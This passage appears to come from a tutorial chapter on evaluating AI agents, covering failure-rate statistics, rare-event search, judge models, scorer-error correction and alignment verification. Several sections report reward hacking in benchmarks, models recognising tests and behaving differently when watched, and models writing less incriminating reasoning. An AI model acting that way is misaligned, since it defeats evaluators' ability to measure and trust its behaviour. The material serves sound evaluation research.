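When there are no failures at all, the exact calculation is easy. A robot that fails with probability *p* gets through *n* runs cleanly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
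|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These are one-sided 95% limits, and above about 30 runs they are close to 3/*n*. The software library imitation, which trains agents from demonstrations, uses 50 episodes by default to evaluate a final policy. That is plenty for estimating an average return, but 50 episodes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of one in 18. The table also assumes that runs are independent, so 300 runs without a failure are much weaker evidence if they took place in ten buildings than if each took place in a different one. The intervals don't account for scoring errors.

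### Telling a 2% failure rate from a 5% one

To compare two robots, the evaluator can work out the number of runs in advance. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting the difference, each robot needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.0671}{0.0009}\approx 585$$

runs if the true failure rates are 2% and 5%. With 100 runs each, the expected result is two failures against five, which chance could easily produce. Running both robots in the same buildings reduces the number only if they tend to fail in the same places.

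Checking one robot against a fixed limit takes fewer runs. Suppose the owner will accept the robot only if its failure rate is below 5%. The evaluator could plan 240 runs and pass the robot if it fails at most six times. A robot with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would pass about 79% of the time. The evaluator has to fix the number of runs and the number of allowed failures beforehand, because adding runs until the result looks good would let more bad robots through.

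### What an average hides

Two robots can have the same average score and pose very different risks. In an invented example with 100 runs of each, Robot A scores 40 every time. Robot B scores 44 in 98 runs, but in the other two it knocks someone over and scores −156.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 40 |
| Interquartile mean | 40 | 44 |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | 40 | −36 |
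| Worst run | 40 | −156 |

The mean doesn't distinguish the robots, and the interquartile mean favours the dangerous one. The tail average, which is the mean of the worst 5% of runs, and the worst single run both show the problem, but neither is very precise. The tail average uses only five runs here, and the worst run tends to get worse as the evaluator adds runs, so the evaluator needs to report the number of runs with both. Agarwal and colleagues recommend performance profiles, which show the whole distribution by plotting the share of runs above each score.

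Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and kept safety violations out of their overall reliability score so that good average behaviour couldn't hide an occasional catastrophe. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, which are rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Because this score is still an average, an agent with minor violations in 4% of runs and an agent with severe ones in 1% both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues also calculate frequency and severity separately, which distinguishes the two agents. If there are few violations, an evaluator can list them all.

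Users who rely on an agent repeatedly also need to know how likely it is to fail at least once. If the robot behaves well in *c* of *m* runs in a building, the estimated chance that *k* runs all go well is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

averaged over buildings. With nine good runs out of ten, the chance for three runs is 84/120, or 70%, so there is a 30% chance of at least one failure. In one of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. For repairing software, a user may be happy with one success in five. For disturbing meetings, what counts is whether all the runs go well, since a later good run doesn't undo an earlier bad one.

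The same average failure rate can also affect users differently. If the robot has a 2% chance of failing on every delivery, a building with 20 deliveries a day has a 33% chance of at least one failure each day. If it instead fails every time in 2% of buildings, most users will never see a failure and a few will see one on every delivery. An evaluator needs repeated runs in each building to tell these cases apart.

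### Searching for rare failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare but serious. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure will happen often.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early experiment on trained agents, showed how much a directed search can help. It tested agents that drove a simulated car, where hitting a wall counted as a catastrophic failure, and agents that kept a simulated humanoid standing, where falling did. The evaluator could choose the shape of the track or the humanoid's starting posture, but only from those that could occur normally.

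Their method relied on earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often. Data from training taught a neural network to predict the chance of failure from a given start. The search then drew many possible starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance, and repeated this until the agent failed. The figures are medians over five agents:

| Task | Random testing: episodes to find a failure | Directed search: episodes to find a failure | Reduction |
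|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and random testing would have needed more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of catching even one fall. The search took about six minutes instead of three days, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method reran starts that had caused failures in training. It found a humanoid failure after a median of 10,000 episodes, but for one agent none of those starts produced a fall.

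The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. That is plausible for falling over, but less so for a wrong goal that only a skilled agent can pursue. The delivery robot learned to shuttle through a doorway only after its steering improved, so a predictor trained on earlier, clumsier versions would have had no examples of that behavior. The search also needs an automatic check for failure, which is easier to write for falling over than for disregarding what the user wanted.

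### From found failures to a failure rate

The search made the humanoid fall about once in 33 episodes, but the agent's real failure rate was about one in 110,000. The search deliberately selected dangerous starting conditions, so its success doesn't directly measure how often the agent fails in normal use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

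The evaluator can recover the rate by sampling dangerous starts more often with known probabilities and then giving them less weight. This is importance sampling:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

Here *p*(*x*) is how often start *x* occurs normally, *q*(*x*) is how often the test uses it, and *c* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose 1% of buildings have glass doors, which the delivery robot sometimes hits. The evaluator runs 500 tests with glass doors and 500 without, and gets 100 failures, all with glass doors. The raw failure rate is 10%. But 50% of the tests had glass doors, compared with 1% of buildings, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The corrected rate is 100 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.2%.

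One failure in an ordinary building would have had a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and doubled the estimate. A corrected estimate is therefore unreliable if the test undersamples other starts that cause failures. Estimating the failure rate requires covering all the important weak spots, even though one is enough to find a failure quickly.

This helps explain why Uesato and colleagues gained less from importance sampling than from the search. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, random testing needed 11,000 driving episodes and 510,000 humanoid episodes, while their method needed 750 and 15,000. They also used their method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions had no recorded failures, so they could not be ranked. The version chosen with importance sampling was more than three times as reliable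 as the one chosen with random testing.

The correction isn't possible if the probabilities are unknown, such as when a tester picks buildings by hunch. If the tester discovers this way that the robot hits glass doors, they can still draw glass-door buildings at random, measure the failure rate there, and multiply it by the share of buildings that have glass doors. This gives the contribution of glass doors to the overall failure rate, but not the contribution of other causes.

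Researchers now apply these ideas to language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested importance sampling on harmful answers. For most questions, estimates from 1,000 outputs matched those from 10,000 ordinary outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but periodically shifts effort towards unfinished outputs that seem more likely to end in failure. To continue an office assistant's half-finished run in several ways, an evaluator would have to copy the files and the booking service as well as the text, so that each continuation starts from the same state.

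## Scoring trajectories with code, people and language models

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which rollouts the evaluator sampled, but not for errors in scoring them. If a scorer flags 5% of well-behaved runs as violations, more runs will only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

| | Code | People | Judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can assess | Anything the log or simulator records as data | Anything they can watch or read, including the manner of doing it | Text, images or video that fit in their input |
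| Cost | Effort to write, then almost nothing per run | High for every run | Low per run, plus the cost of checking them against people |
| Typical errors | Missing what the programmer didn't foresee, flagging harmless technicalities | Tiredness, differing standards, details missed in long logs | Details missed in long logs, a weakness for length and fluent wording, the same mistake in run after run |

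### What code can settle

For the delivery robot, a program can check whose room the parcel ended up in, whether a fire door stayed open and whether the robot entered an occupied meeting room, but it can't easily detect whether the people in the meeting minded.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses code to detect seven of 11 kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents, and a judge model to detect the other four. The code compares the project's files before and after the run to find files that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked, and it parses the programs to find unwanted edits. The judge model checks whether the agent failed to read the files it needed, changed its computing environment unnecessarily, wasted resources, or failed to do the task.

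Even exact checks need some interpretation. Running a program can alter text files or leave temporary files behind, so Do and colleagues filtered out the temporary files and checked by hand whether the agent had intended the other changes.

Scores from code and judge models can also differ because they measure different things. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work in simulated phone apps, using pictures the user sends. Code compares the final records in the apps with the expected ones and gives partial credit for near matches, so an appointment with the right title on the wrong day earns some credit even though it is no use to the user. A judge model reads the whole run and passes it only if the agent completed the task, followed instructions, used its tools properly, caused no side effects and got its facts right. Qwen 3.5-4B scored slightly higher than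 Gemini 3.0 Flash on the code's measure (0.641 against 0.619), but the judge passed 11.6% of the Qwen model's runs and 36.4% of the Gemini model's.

Final records also don't show how the agent produced the result. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses separate checklists for the finished work and for the procedure the agent was supposed to follow. Claude Haiku 4.5 met every item on the finished-work checklist in 12.6% of tasks, but every item on the procedure checklist in 2.4%.

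### Asking people

Human ratings are the standard for checking the other scorers, because the goal is to measure what a user would accept. Raters should be blinded, meaning they don't know which agent produced a run, which agent the developers hope will win, or how another scorer judged the run. For the robot, this means removing labels from the videos and mixing the two robots' runs in random order. For a language model, it may mean deleting the model's name from the log.

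The evaluator then has to choose between ratings and comparisons. An absolute rating, such as the 1-to-5 scale Kwon's ten users applied to their negotiating agents, can show whether a run was good enough. But two raters may give the same run different scores because one is stricter. If each rater scores runs from every agent, a strict rater at least lowers all the agents' scores alike.

In a paired comparison, raters choose the better of two runs, so they don't need a shared scale. The MineRL BASALT competition used this method for Minecraft tasks that had no reward function, such as building a house in the style of a village. People watched recordings of two agents attempting the same task and chose which did better. As with a ranking, the winner may still be unacceptable, so an evaluator can also ask whether each run was acceptable. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 for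 five agents to 45 for ten.

Written rules make either method more consistent. Do and colleagues told their annotators to judge only what was in the log, to decide each kind of violation separately, and not to flag ambiguous cases of wasted resources. They listed what counted as a change to the computing environment, such as installing packages, and what didn't, such as routine edits to the file the user had asked about. Three people independently labelled each of 200 runs, and the majority label became the reference.

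It's worth trying the rules on practice runs first. If raters can't agree on whether driving past an open meeting-room door disturbs the meeting, the criterion needs another sentence, and a majority vote would only hide the ambiguity.

### Cohen's kappa

Two scorers can agree often by luck. If each of them passes 90% of runs at random, they will agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

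$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreements, and *P*ₑ is the share expected if each scorer kept the same overall pass rate but gave verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for less.

Ma and colleagues had three experts label 100 runs and compared their judge model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with the majority. Their reported totals imply these counts:

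| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| **Judge: fail** | 12 | 54 | 66 |
| **Total** | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The judge and the majority agreed on 86 runs, so *P*ₒ is 0.86. By chance, both would pass a run with probability 0.34 × 0.44 = 0.150 and both would fail it with probability 0.66 × 0.56 = 0.370, so *P*ₑ is 0.519. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.519)/(1 − 0.519), or 0.71. Pairs of experts had an average kappa of 0.78, so the judge was somewhat less reliable than another expert would have been.

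Kappa gives wrongful passes and wrongful failures equal weight, though one usually matters more. This judge failed 12 runs that people passed and passed only two that people failed. Wrongly failing a run is the safer error in a test of alignment, but readers need the full table to see which error the judge makes more often.

Looser measures of agreement can be almost meaningless. To audit their tasks and checklists, Li and colleagues had two experts rate them from 1 to 5, and reported that 95.9% of the paired ratings were within one point. Both experts' ratings averaged about 4.5, but two people choosing between 4 and 5 at random would also average about 4.5 and would be within one point 100% of the time.

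### When violations are rare

Do and colleagues compared three judge models with their annotators on the same 200 runs. Each cell gives the raw agreement, followed by kappa.

| What the judge had to decide | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5%, 0.85 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 85.0%, −0.01 |
| Did it follow the instructions? | 72.0%, 0.37 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 70.5%, −0.03 |
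| Did it change its environment unnecessarily? | 92.5%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 74.0%, −0.01 |
| Did it waste resources? | 93.5%, −0.02 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Do and colleagues conclude from percentage agreement that judges agree strongly with people on everything except following instructions. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, support this only for Gemini on reading files. The other two judges agreed with people on 85% of the verdicts about reading files, but chance alone would produce about that much agreement. One judge model's success on a question is therefore no reason to trust another model with it.

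The researchers attribute the values near zero to rarity, since hardly any of the 200 runs contained an environment violation. Kappa is indeed unreliable in such cases. But 15 disagreements and a negative kappa also mean that Gemini and the annotators never flagged the same run. A judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with the annotators at least as often. So this check gives no evidence that Gemini can detect environment violations, although the benchmark relies on it for its violation rates, which reach 53% of runs for one agent.

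The remedy is to label more violations, which an evaluator can do by having people review extra runs that the judge flagged and by adding runs in which a tester deliberately broke the rule. The evaluator should then report the share of real violations that the judge flags and, separately, the share of clean runs that it does not flag.

### What to give a judge model

A judge can work from the full log, the final state, a video or a summary. The full log leaves nothing out, but its length causes mistakes. Do and colleagues found that their judges' disagreements with people were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs. The final state is short but doesn't show how the agent reached it. Video suits robots, and GPT-4.1 rated recordings of a humanoid for the Reward Design Agent, but a judge that receives only some of the frames may miss a brief collision. A summary takes the least work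 to judge, but the judge learns only what the writer includes. The agent under test shouldn't write it, because it may leave out a relevant action, such as cancelling a booking.

One compromise is to give the judge the final state and the log with numbered steps, and require it to cite the steps that support each verdict. A person can then check a disputed verdict in a minute or two.

The rubric matters as much as the evidence. Li and colleagues had a model draft their checklists, then had two experts split compound rules into single checks, remove superficial points about formatting, and replace vague descriptions with explicit conditions for passing and failing. For the delivery robot, "behaved considerately" might become "did not enter a room where a meeting was in progress" and "closed every fire door it opened". Allowing the verdict "unclear" and sending those runs to people also helps.

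The judge, GPT-5.5, then agreed with people on about 96% of 941 such decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. When Li and colleagues used it to score the same runs again, 3.3% of its decisions changed, which is close to its rate of disagreement with people. An evaluator can reduce this noise by running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict. This won't fix errors that come from misinterpreting a rule, because the judge will probably repeat them all three times.

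These decisions came from one agent's runs on 50 tasks. Small differences between judges on individual items can become large differences in how many tasks pass the whole checklist. By GPT-5.5's verdicts, Claude Opus 4.8 met 82% of the items about the finished work on average, and met all of them in 52% of tasks. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, put the average at 78% but found all items met in only 30% of tasks. If a stricter judge fails one in twenty of the items another judge passes, then over eight items it will pass only about two thirds as many complete checklists (0.95⁸ = 0.66). By people's verdicts, the agent met all the items in 54% of tasks, so the stricter judge was probably wrong here. Both judges ranked the three agents they scored in the same order, which supports using either to compare agents but doesn't settle how often an agent meets every item.

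### Two judges on 1,258 runs

*BAITBENCH* shows how much a judge's reliability depends on the question it is asked. In its three tasks, agents built models to predict a value from a table of data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one.

In the entity-overlap task, rows from the same source, such as one user or device, appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up the source's average instead of making a real prediction. In the near-duplicate task, every public test row had near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer. In the no-signal task, the labels were coin flips. No legitimate method could do better than about 50%, so the right response was to report that there was nothing to learn.

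The researchers ran seven agents and gave two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the same evidence: the files each agent read and wrote, its calls to the scoring program, its final code and write-up, and its scores on both test sets. The researchers also told the judges which shortcut each task contained. The table shows the share of runs that each judge flagged as reward hacking and how often the two agreed.

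| Task | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by GPT | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | 81.1% | 84.0% | 96.7% | 0.89 |
| Near duplicates | 71.7% | 73.3% | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| No signal | 11.7% | 21.0% | 86.4% | 0.52 |
| All runs | 54.8% | 59.4% | 93.6% | 0.87 |

The two judges agreed on 86.4% of runs in the no-signal task, but of the 96 runs that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 41.

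Part of the difference is explained by where the evidence was. Both judges flagged 409 runs in which at least one of them found the exploit in the submitted code, and the lines they cited typically made up 9% of the program. In the 41 no-signal runs that both flagged, the evidence was in the run's history, and the judges typically cited about half of the steps.

The no-signal task also had no clear boundary between overfitting and luck. On the smallest version, with 20 public test rows, guessing produces scores with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so a score of 60% could be either. The researchers say the two judges drew the line in different places. Code could have set one threshold for both judges by calculating how large a gap between public and hidden scores chance would explain.

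The rubric affected the result too. The instructions told agents to use the public test labels only through the scoring program, but on the no-signal task, agents often read the labels directly and used them to compare candidate models. The judges' rubric didn't count this as reward hacking unless it carried over into the submitted solution. The 16% average for this task therefore covers only reward hacking in the submissions. Counting every violation of the instructions would give a higher figure for the same runs.

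To check the judges, the researchers collected 31 blind human labels, mostly on cases chosen to be difficult. After they removed the unclear ones, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 89%, and because most of the cases were hard, it doesn't estimate the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs. The two judges agreed with each other in 23 of the 25 cases, but the human label differed from their shared verdict in five of those. Two judges with the same rubric and evidence can make the same mistake, so they still need to be checked against human labels even when the kappa between them is high. A third judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with the first two on 94% and 96% of all runs, but this also measures only agreement between models.

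### Easy and hard judgements

Judging is easier when the evidence is in one place and the rule specifies exactly what to look for. Most of the files-read verdicts and SkillForgeBench's single checks met both conditions, as did the task in EvilGenie, where GPT-5 read a short program and decided whether it contained hard-coded answers.

Deciding whether an agent followed all its instructions is harder because the judge has to keep track of every requirement and every action, including later actions that undo earlier ones. Suppose the office assistant books a courier in step 12, finds a clash in step 40 and cancels the courier in step 41. A judge that stops reading at the booking confirmation will miss the cancellation and pass the run. The evaluator can simplify the task by using code to list the bookings before and after the run, then asking the judge only whether the user had authorised each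 change.

Judging what an agent was aware of is even harder. *BAITBENCH* used Gemini 3 Flash to decide whether agents had recognised their own shortcuts, and 28 of Gemini's 675 answers contradicted the explanation or supporting fields given with them. A program can find such contradictions without human labels.

### Testing a judge with spoiled trajectories

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes three errors to expect from judges of agent trajectories. A judge may prefer a longer trajectory even if the extra steps add nothing, and it may miss a wrong value passed to a tool or a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

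In the proposed test, the tester takes a correct trajectory and makes a copy of it worse, for example by changing a value, removing a required value or repeating steps. The judge sees the original and the copy in both orders and picks the better one. Because the tester knows which is the original, nobody has to label anything.

KC defines nine ways to spoil a trajectory but reports results only for written answers, so how often judges make these errors on trajectories is unknown. The judge was also small, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. It preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 trials in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. In English, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs, although it chose the original only 7 percentage points more often when the original came first. A small average bias can therefore occur alongside many unstable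 verdicts. Running every comparison in both orders reveals them, and the evaluator can count a changed verdict as a tie.

The method adapts easily to verdicts on single runs. An evaluator could take 50 good runs of the office assistant, change the courier's pickup time from 15:00 to 16:00 in a copy of each, and have the judge score all 100 separately. This would measure how many wrong times the judge catches and how many good runs it wrongly fails. The booking service's confirmation must also change to 16:00, as it would after a real mistake, because the judge may otherwise notice that it doesn't match the request. Someone should also check that each altered run is worse than the original, since removing a step sometimes only removes an unnecessary one.

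### Judges and agents from the same maker

A judge may be lenient toward models from its own developer. *BAITBENCH* tested this by measuring the gap between its Claude and GPT judges on agents from other developers, then checking whether the gap changed on agents from the judges' own developers. The Claude judge showed no extra leniency (−0.8 percentage points, interval −4.2 to 2.5). The GPT judge's estimated leniency was 2.5 points (−0.1 to 4.9), so a modest bias remains possible. Ma and colleagues rescored every run with judges from two other developers, and the rankings of the agents hardly changed.

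The risk also extends to the test materials. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write their tasks and draft checklists, so they left GPT models out of their ranking in case the material was unusually familiar to those models.

These precautions deal with favouritism, but the judge and agent may also miss the same problems. If both learned from similar text that a helpful assistant does whatever it takes to get the courier booked, the judge won't penalise the agent for cancelling a colleague's booking, and a judge from another company may not either. Only people who know what the user wants are likely to notice the mistake.

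### Correcting a rate for scorer error

Once people have labelled a sample, the evaluator can correct the judge's overall figure. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. If *r* is the observed violation rate, the estimated true rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{r+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

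If a judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity and flags 12% of runs, the estimated true violation rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3%. In 1,000 runs with 93 real violations, the judge would catch about 75 of them and wrongly flag about 45 of the 907 clean runs. That makes 120 flags, matching the observed 12%, and more than a third of them are false alarms.

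A judge with 95% specificity flags 5% of clean runs. If it flags 5% of all runs, the formula estimates a violation rate of zero, because every flag could be a false alarm. To measure violations that rare, an evaluator needs a more specific judge or people to check every flag.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. If the 95% specificity came from 100 clean runs, the true value could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, which would put the corrected rate between about 1% and 13%, before allowing for other uncertainty. The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in the test as in the labelled sample, so hand-picked difficult cases, like those in *BAITBENCH*, are unsuitable for estimating its error rates.

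The correction can change a study's conclusion. Ma and colleagues write that even the strongest model, Claude 4.5 Opus, completes fewer than half of their tasks, because their judge passed 48.8% of its runs. In the labelled sample, the judge passed 32 of the 44 runs that people passed (73%) and failed 54 of the 56 that people failed (96%). Using passes in place of violations, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.488+0.964-1}{0.727+0.964-1}\approx 0.65$$

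So the model may well have completed about two thirds of the tasks. Given the sample, the judge's 73% could be anywhere from 58% to 84%, but the corrected rate stays above half across that range. This assumes that the judge is as strict with this model as with the others in the sample. Ma and colleagues warn that their pass rates are lower bounds, but by the same arithmetic that holds only above about 12%, because below that level the few false passes outnumber the missed successes. The correction leaves the weakest model's 11.6% unchanged, so the true gap between the two models is probably wider than the reported one.

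### Dividing the work

An evaluator can avoid some of these assumptions by having people check samples of the test's own runs. Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 runs. Code scores everything about parcels and doors, and a judge model reads the logs and flags 120 runs for disturbing a meeting. People review all 120 and confirm 75. They also review a random 200 of the 880 unflagged runs and find four violations that the judge missed.

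Four in 200 is 2%, which suggests about 18 missed violations among the 880. The total is then about 93 in 1,000, or 9.3%. The number missed could plausibly be from 7 to 44, so the rate is between about 8% and 12%. This is much narrower than the range from the formula, and it doesn't depend on how the judge performed on an earlier test. People had to read 320 logs instead of 1,000.

If reviewers had checked only the flagged runs, they would have measured a rate of 7.5% and seen no sign that anything was missing. With fewer reviewers, checking a random half of the flagged runs would be better than skipping the unflagged ones.

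Two people should label at least some of the runs independently, so that the evaluator can report how well they agree. If they disagree about a run, a third person can decide, preferably the user whose parcel it was. The evaluator should repeat the check for each new version of the robot, because a new version may disturb meetings in a way that the judge doesn't recognise.

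## Deciding what a test result supports

Suppose the delivery robot behaves as intended in 300 office buildings that an evaluator drew at random, and the scorers made no mistakes. Its failure rate in other buildings of that kind is probably no higher than about 1%. That figure doesn't apply to a hospital, because the evaluator drew only from office buildings. An owner who wants to use the robot in a hospital needs some other reason to expect good behaviour there, such as evidence that the robot has the right goal and will pursue it anywhere.

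### A driver's test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out when a short test could provide that evidence. They compare it to a driver's test, which the tester designs once and any robot can take. They call a robot ε-aligned in an environment if, from every state *s*, its expected return is within ε of the best possible:

$$V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi'}(s)\le\varepsilon$$

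*R* is a reward that expresses what the person wants, *V*\* is the best achievable expected return, and the other term is the return the robot's policy π′ achieves. The tester looks for the smallest test that keeps the rates of false passes (misaligned robots that pass) and false fails (aligned robots that fail) below chosen limits.

In one example, a robot crosses an island drawn as a grid. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each land cell and 50 for each water cell. The tester asks the robot two questions, each about which of two paths it prefers. One checks that it would rather reach the goal than keep walking on land, and the other that it would rather walk on land than enter the water. The tester can't tell from the answers exactly how much the robot values each kind of cell. But a robot that gets both right will act optimally everywhere on that island, provided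 it always picks the best actions for some reward that depends on the same three kinds of cell.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments can be enough to verify alignment in infinitely many others. The proof relies on offering gambles to the robot.

Suppose the delivery robot's user values each time step at 1 if the parcel is on the addressee's desk, 0.6 if it is in the mail room and 0 if it is broken. In the test environments, the robot can leave a parcel in the mail room or press a button that either puts it on the desk permanently or breaks it. If the button works 55% of the time, pressing it is worth 0.55 per step, so the robot should leave the parcel in the mail room. If the button works 65% of the time, the robot should press it. A robot that makes both choices must value the mail room at between 0.55 and 0.65, on a scale where its worst outcome is 0 and its best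 is 1.

With more possible outcomes, the tester offers a similar gamble in every state, with odds slightly too low in one environment and slightly too high in the other. If the robot's values are all within δ of the user's, its loss of return in any environment with the same states is at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With δ = 0.05 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the robot loses at most 1 out of a maximum return of 10. (The proof divides by the difference between the robot's best and worst rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot that values everything equally. Any answer is optimal for such a robot, and it could pass by luck.)

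### Why the guarantee rarely applies to neural networks

The result depends on strong conditions. The user has to know the numerical value of every state, and the tester has to be able to build any environment. Each of the two "queries" also requires the robot's complete policy in an environment. With a thousand states, a single query contains a thousand choices, and a robot with a camera has too many possible observations for anyone to check them all.

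Rationality is the hardest condition to meet. If the robot is rational, the tester can infer its values from its behaviour and use them to predict what it will do elsewhere. But a trained network may not have one set of values that explains what it does everywhere. The CoinRun agent's critic gave its highest value to the position just before the end wall, yet the agent ran straight through the wall when it could. A network that has never encountered a parcel-breaking button may also press or ignore it for reasons unrelated to how it values the mail room.

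Brown and colleagues show that if the tester can't assume an agent is rational and can only watch it choose actions, no finite number of observations can prove exact alignment, because even an agent that acts at random might choose correctly every time. For 20 choices between two doors, the chance of that is about one in a million. Testing is therefore still useful, but the tester has to accept some rate of false passes.

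The experiments suggest that the method can tolerate some departures from the ideal. In a driving simulation, the best tests classified every reward function correctly when a program simulated the person, and one of these tests needed only six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

Even if the robot were perfect, its test results wouldn't show the owner how it would behave in a hospital, because the theorem covers new environments only if they have the same states as the tested ones. It would cover a different arrangement of corridors, but not a patient on a trolley, because the evaluator hasn't tested how the robot values patients. To support a claim about hospitals, the evaluator has to test in them, or at least build distinguishing environments with patients in them.

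### When the agent recognises the test

A pass is evidence of alignment only to the extent that a misaligned agent would have been less likely to pass. Suppose an AI office assistant cancels colleagues' bookings in 5% of real tasks but never when it detects a test. If it detects every test, it will pass them all, as a well-behaved assistant would, so a pass doesn't help the evaluator tell the two apart.

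Clean runs are weaker evidence if the assistant recognises some of them as tests. If it recognises half of 300 clean runs, only the other 150 show how it behaves when it thinks a task is real, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. The evaluator usually won't know which runs to exclude.

Training can make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Awareness at that level could still distort a test result only modestly. If a model misbehaved in 10% of the runs it took to be real and in none of those it recognised as tests, a 20.6% recognition rate would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour from 10% to 7.9%. A 90% recognition rate would lower it to 1%.

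More recent work separates recognising a test from exploiting it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's safety tests, uses "metagaming" for any reasoning by the model about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A model that notices a test but behaves as it would have anyway does not distort the measurement.

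OpenAI measures metagaming in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, so it misses anything the model recognises but doesn't write down. This problem may be getting worse. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. A fall in written metagaming could therefore mean that a model is less aware of tests, or only that it writes about them less.

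Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. If the model believes the people and companies in a simulation are fictional, it may attack them more readily than it would attack real ones, in which case the test overstates the danger.

### Checking for evaluation awareness

The easiest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to search its written reasoning for remarks about tests. An evaluator can also show the model a mixture of logs from tests and real use and ask which are which. If it can't tell them apart, the test is at least hard to recognise from the log. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built scenarios to test whether coding assistants would sabotage safety research. According to a summary by Nexairi Mentis, the models couldn't reliably distinguish these scenarios from real deployment.

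Changing the clues that suggest a test is more informative because it shows whether recognising the test affects the agent's behaviour. The evaluator runs the same task in two versions, one with round numbers, invented company names and an empty calendar, and the other with the clutter of a real office. Suppose the assistant cancels someone's booking in 4 of 200 runs of the artificial version and 18 of 200 runs of the realistic one. The rate in the artificial version would be a poor guide to real use. Developers can also try to suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

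Tests can also be built from real work. OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment using more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, which should look less artificial than scenarios written for a test. But these tasks represent work inside OpenAI, and the company warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

These checks can detect some of the cases in which a model recognises a test, but none can prove that it hasn't recognised one.

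### The Hugging Face incident

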